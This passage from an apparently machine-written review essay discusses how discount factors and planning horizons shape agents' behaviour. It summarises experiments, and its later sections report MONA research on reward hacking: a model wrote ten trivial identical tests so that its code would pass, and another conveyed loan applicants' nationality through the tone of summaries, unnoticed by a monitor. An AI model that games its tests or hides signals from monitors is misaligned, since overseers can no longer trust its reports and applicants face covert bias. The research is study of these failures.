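All four measures rank settling first, but only the coherence score puts pacing far above staying put, because it rewards transitions instead of states. If MEG also allowed any reward on transitions, every policy in the table would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this, noting that every deterministic policy is fully goal-directed towards its own actions.

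The discount factor appears in Orseau and colleagues' formula for an agent's value, but it had no effect on their results. Each goal was a single balloon with a reward of 1, and moves always succeeded, so the optimal policy was a shortest path for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Including agents with different discount factors in the average would help only if the possible goals involved conflicts between near and far rewards.

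A system's probability of being an agent doesn't show whether it is short-sighted or plans ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can play well without searching through future moves. Its mechanical description is a long list of numbers, so the goal of winning is a much simpler explanation of its play. Training has already built foresight into its reactions, just as the rewards in the three rooms make a greedy agent act like a patient one.

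### Simple goals that need complex policies

Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), includes a measure of agency based on complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces something. As Xu and Rivera restate it, a policy's score is

max over goals of [complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the goal].

The description of the goal includes the agent's assumed prior beliefs about the world. A policy scores highly if it achieves something that is easy to describe but hard to do. A strong Go player would score highly, since the rules for winning are short but any policy that wins as often might need a long program. A random policy scores close to zero, because any goal that singles it out is about as complex as the policy itself.

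The measure gives only low scores in small MDPs. A policy's score can't exceed its own complexity, because the policy always does at least as well as itself. With ten states and four actions, 20 bits and a short program to read them are enough to specify any policy. Pacing is among the simplest policies and scores close to zero.

The discount factor can enter as part of the goal, but it hardly affects the score. In a known environment, the same short program can compute the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 or γ = 0.99, and its running time doesn't count towards the measure. Orseau and colleagues face a similar problem if they measure devices by program length alone, because a general-purpose planner then adds only a fixed length to a device's program. They suggest using a prior that also penalises computing time. Since planning further ahead usually takes longer, such a measure could in principle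 depend on the horizon.

### Measuring the horizon itself

An observer who controls the rewards can measure an agent's horizon directly. Suppose the agent is in a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the observer offers a loop that gives a reward of 1 per step at various distances. If the agent goes to the better loop when it is six steps away but not when it is seven, γ must lie between 0.891 and 0.906. This assumes that the agent acts optimally and values the rewards as the observer intended.

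If the rewards are unknown, observing several agents that share them can help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a method for recovering the shared reward function and each agent's discount factor. In specially designed environments, a search over discount factors in steps of 0.01 found that only the true ones could reproduce all the policies.

In a small example with only two agents, however, every pair of discount factors was consistent with some reward function. About 40% of these reward functions gave large errors on new tasks. Adding agents can solve the problem of unknown rewards, but two may not be enough.

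Another approach is to give the agent different goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) studies policies that take a goal as an input, and defines when such a policy is nearly optimal for a set of goals from every starting state. An observer could turn this definition into a measure of the horizon by including goals that take more and more steps. Success on the longer goals would show that the policy takes distant consequences into account, and the observer wouldn't need to guess its rewards or discount factor.

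*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) defines short-sightedness by how far ahead a policy looks instead of by γ. A policy in the paper's depth-d class ranks actions only by their cost and by what the agent could observe within d steps. For every d, there is a task that a planner looking d + 2 steps ahead can solve but no policy in the class can, so an agent that solves it isn't in the class. These tasks require the agent to build up a chain of capabilities that become useful only later, and one can always add another step to the chain.

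But the class leaves out policies that explore without direction and policies that rank actions by an unrestricted score, such as one from a language model. An unrestricted score could already favour acquiring useful capabilities, so an agent could solve the task without looking ahead.

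## Evidence from trained agents

Most of the results so far are about exactly optimal policies. A trained agent only approximates one, because it learns from limited experience and may never try the actions that lead to the best rewards. Researchers have varied γ or shortened the training horizon in other ways, both for agents that play small games and for language models. They mostly measured how well the agents performed, not how far into the future they pursued reward.

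### Learned policies in Taxi

Xu and Rivera also applied their coherence score to learned policies. They used Taxi, a game in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and delivers them to one of four destinations. They trained 50 agents on rewards drawn by URS and 50 on rewards drawn by USS, each for 10,000 episodes with γ = 0.99. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

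Value iteration can easily solve Taxi, which has only 500 states and six actions, but Xu and Rivera used learning because they considered exact solutions intractable here. They could have compared each learned policy with the exact optimum for the same rewards, which would have directly tested whether results about optimal policies also hold for learned ones.

The classifiers for Taxi were graph networks, which take into account how states connect. With enough training, they could tell USS policies from URS policies with a test loss below 0.2. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while a loss of 0.2 means the classifier typically gives the correct label a probability of about 82%. The classifiers had failed at this task in the ten-state MDPs. The better classifier may have helped, and so may the much sparser rewards, since USS gave full-sized rewards to only five of Taxi's 500 states.

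Even so, a USS policy in Taxi need not pursue a distant goal. The destination never changes during an episode, so the states form four separate groups. With five rewards, half of them negative on average, about half of the groups contain no positive full-sized reward.

Xu and Rivera then tested the classifiers on other policies, including those of agents trained on Taxi's own rewards: +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for anything else. These rewards are fairly sparse, but the classifiers rated the policies as URS. Xu and Rivera suggest that this may be because an agent can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas an agent with a random reward on some state can keep collecting it.

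In the follow-up post from spring 2024, classifiers rated similar agents as products of sparse rewards, but only up to about 10,000 episodes of training, after which the rating fell. Those classifiers had learned from agents trained for 1,000 episodes, with rewards only on terminal states in the sparse case. In the later paper, the rating stayed close to URS regardless of training length, so the two versions differ in both the rating and its trend.

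Another test gave clearer negative evidence. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which makes the policy incoherent by Wentworth's definition. The classifiers' ratings hardly changed, and they also stayed the same after a different set of changes that left the taxi standing still wherever it had stood still before. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were measuring something other than coherence, perhaps how often the policy stays put. They call their generalisation results inconclusive.

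They also checked whether the learned values fit Wentworth's equation, in which an action is worth as much as the state it leads to. The gap between the two values grew during training. But Q-learning moves an action's value towards its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so the gap should approach the size of the reward, which is 1 for most moves and 10 for an illegal pick-up. The growing gap therefore shows only that the agents were learning Taxi's rewards.

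Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Meta's 2023 language model Llama-2-7B on maths word problems. They calculated the training loss either on every token (a short piece of text), which they called dense, or on only one or ten random tokens per text, which they called sparse. A classifier could use the models' internal activations to distinguish dense-loss models from sparse-loss ones, even in models fine-tuned on a different set of problems.

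This "sparse loss" is only analogous to sparse reward. A sparse reward changes which policy is best, because the agent must travel to the few places that give reward. The loss on a few random tokens is on average the same as the loss on all of them, so the model has the same objective with a noisier training signal. This training also has no horizon to detect, since the model's prediction for one token does not affect the text it sees next.

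### Balancing a pole at five discount factors

Unlike these experiments, Lefebvre and Durand's varied γ. They used CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 per step until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a neural network's policy through small updates. To imitate poor sensors, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 1 to the agent's readings of position, speed, angle and rotation. They trained ten agents for each combination of noise level and discount factor, 150 in all, and tested each on 100 new runs.

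Without noise, the exactly optimal policies should be the same for every positive discount factor. A policy that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps collects every available reward, so it is optimal at any γ. At γ = 0 every policy is optimal, because the next reward is 1 whatever the agent does.

In practice, the agents with γ = 0.98 did best. A learner has to detect that a fall is coming, and the table shows that a fall ten steps away has little effect on the return at lower discount factors.

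| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of the return lost if the pole falls after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.00006% |
| 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.73 | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 82% |

An episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.21 radians. With noise of 0.1, about half that limit, agents with shorter horizons could do better than those with γ = 0.98. No agent learned the task when the noise was 1, nearly five times the limit.

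Lefebvre and Durand attribute the result for moderate noise to the agent's poorer view of its state, which means it gains less from looking far ahead. Distant rewards may also be harder to learn from when they depend on many noisy decisions, much as a planner with a poor model can do better with a lower γ. In either case, raising γ in training does not reliably produce an agent that does better in the long run.

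### Learning with several horizons

The best training horizon also depends on where the rewards are. In the foraging task of Samiei and colleagues, the items lie in two clusters on opposite sides of the grid. The best horizon rose from 16 steps to 32 as the clusters became more spread out. Higher discount factors also did better when there were fewer items.

Samiei and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a separate table of action values for each of several discount factors. A small network gives each table a weight that depends on the current state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average. Training adjusts the network to make this average predict the undiscounted return.

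Samiei and colleagues ran this learner ten times on their foraging, lava and vanishing-prize tasks in turn. Each task lasted 4,000 episodes and offered at most 40 points. The agents scored between 36 and 40, about as well as the best agents with a single discount factor. In the last task, every run learned to fetch the prize, worth 36 points, but the agents collected the smaller rewards, worth four points in total, less consistently. The researchers reset the exploration and learning rates at each change of task, so the experiment doesn't show that the learner can detect a change by itself.

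The weights did not predict the agents' behaviour well. In the last task, four runs put most weight on discount factors that work well there, while five gave more weight to worse ones. The agents still fetched the prize in all of these runs, even where an ordinary agent with the same discount factor fails to. This may be because values calculated over a longer horizon tend to be larger, so a table with a small weight can still determine the action.

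### Discounting long answers

Discounting can shorten the reasoning that language models do before they answer. Ayoub and colleagues trained four models on maths problems. The reward for correctness was γᴷ for a correct answer, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and zero for a wrong one. They gave a separate, undiscounted reward for using the right format.

For γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy still puts accuracy first and uses length only to break ties, as in the tasks with a time limit described earlier. A simple bound gives a γ that is close enough:

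1. Suppose that no answer has more than H reasoning tokens. A policy that is correct with probability p then earns between pγᴴ and p.
2. Let p* be the highest accuracy that any available policy achieves, and suppose that every less accurate policy is worse by at least Δ. If there are finitely many policies, such a gap always exists.
3. A most accurate policy earns at least p*γᴴ, and a less accurate one earns at most p* − Δ. So accuracy comes first whenever γᴴ > 1 − Δ/p*.

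For an accuracy of 91%, a gap of one percentage point and a limit of 786 tokens, any γ above 0.999986 is enough. This bound is cautious because most answers are much shorter than the limit.

With a lower γ, saving tokens can be worth some wrong answers. Suppose one policy uses 218 tokens and is right 91% of the time, and another uses 170 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, the shorter policy earns more discounted reward if its accuracy is above 90.6%, and at γ = 0.999 if it is above 87%. At γ = 0.9, it would earn more even with 1% accuracy.

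The table gives the results on the main benchmarks, where accuracy is the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | −22% |
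| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | −37% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | −14% |

The large gains on AMC 2023 come from a test with only 40 questions, so ten percentage points are four questions. The stable accuracy also results partly from how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model and dataset, they took the setting with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run. Still, the results show that such settings exist and that their accuracy mostly carries over to new problems. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

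The theory describes the best available policy, which training may not find. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model pushed too quickly towards short answers can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They therefore penalised large departures from a recent version of the model. They also discounted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from large numbers.

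### Shorter horizons and reward hacking

A shorter horizon can also change which strategies an agent learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prevent some forms of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks need at least two steps, one to set up the hack and another to collect the reward. An agent that learns only from its next reward has no incentive to take the first step.

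Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to help later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also influenced how the model wrote them. After about 500 training steps, it wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

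In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that did not use nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by learning to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The MONA model stayed at about 0.4.

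Both tasks have only two steps, so they compare a horizon of one step with a horizon of two. Farquhar and colleagues tested longer horizons with Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can push in both boxes and collect two rewards if it first blocks the camera with one of them.

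Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration to plan from one step to the full 50 steps ahead. With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. Agents could plan further ahead without hacking when blocking the camera took more boxes.

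They also trained agents on the task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA and perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA can also remove a hack that the agent has already learned. When Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always hacked, training with MONA replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning from scratch. This suggests that MONA works by changing the incentive, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

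Unlike a low γ, a strict limit on the horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it. For example, suppose that blocking the camera delays the first box by five steps and the second box follows five steps later. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, hacking is worth γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ times as much as pushing in one box. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.94, so the optimal agent does not hack, but it does if γ is above 0.908. It would also hack at 0.9 if the second box were worth twice as much.

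Shortening the horizon doesn't help if the approval depends on what happens later. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still trained on one step at a time. MONA also cannot prevent hacks that take a single step, and it may stop an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not recognise.

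Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack, so this run is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

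### The training γ and the learned horizon

The Camera Dropbox agents show that γ may not describe the horizon used in training. Heath notes that the PPO code sets γ to 1.0. MONA shortens the horizon by splitting each episode into single steps, so the same γ can be used with very different horizons.

Training at γ = 0 can also produce far-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the optimal value of the next state, an agent that maximises only its immediate reward plus approval is optimal for the whole task. The overseer does the planning in this case. The same construction made a greedy agent behave like a patient one in the three rooms.

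A policy's long-range behaviour can also come from sources other than the discount factor. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs. They add that if developers give a model a particular character, it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning does not directly encourage. A short-sighted agent can also start a longer strategy by accident if the first step brings a high immediate reward.

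Conversely, an agent trained with a high γ can remain short-sighted because it never finds the distant reward. Suppose an agent with two actions has learned to stay in a loop that pays 0.5 per step, and a loop that pays 1 is ten steps away. At γ = 0.99 the optimal policy is to leave. But if the agent acts at random 5% of the time and otherwise heads back towards the loop it knows, its chance of taking ten steps in a row in the right direction is about 1 in 10¹⁶ per attempt. It will almost certainly stay where it is, which would be the optimal policy at γ = 0.9.
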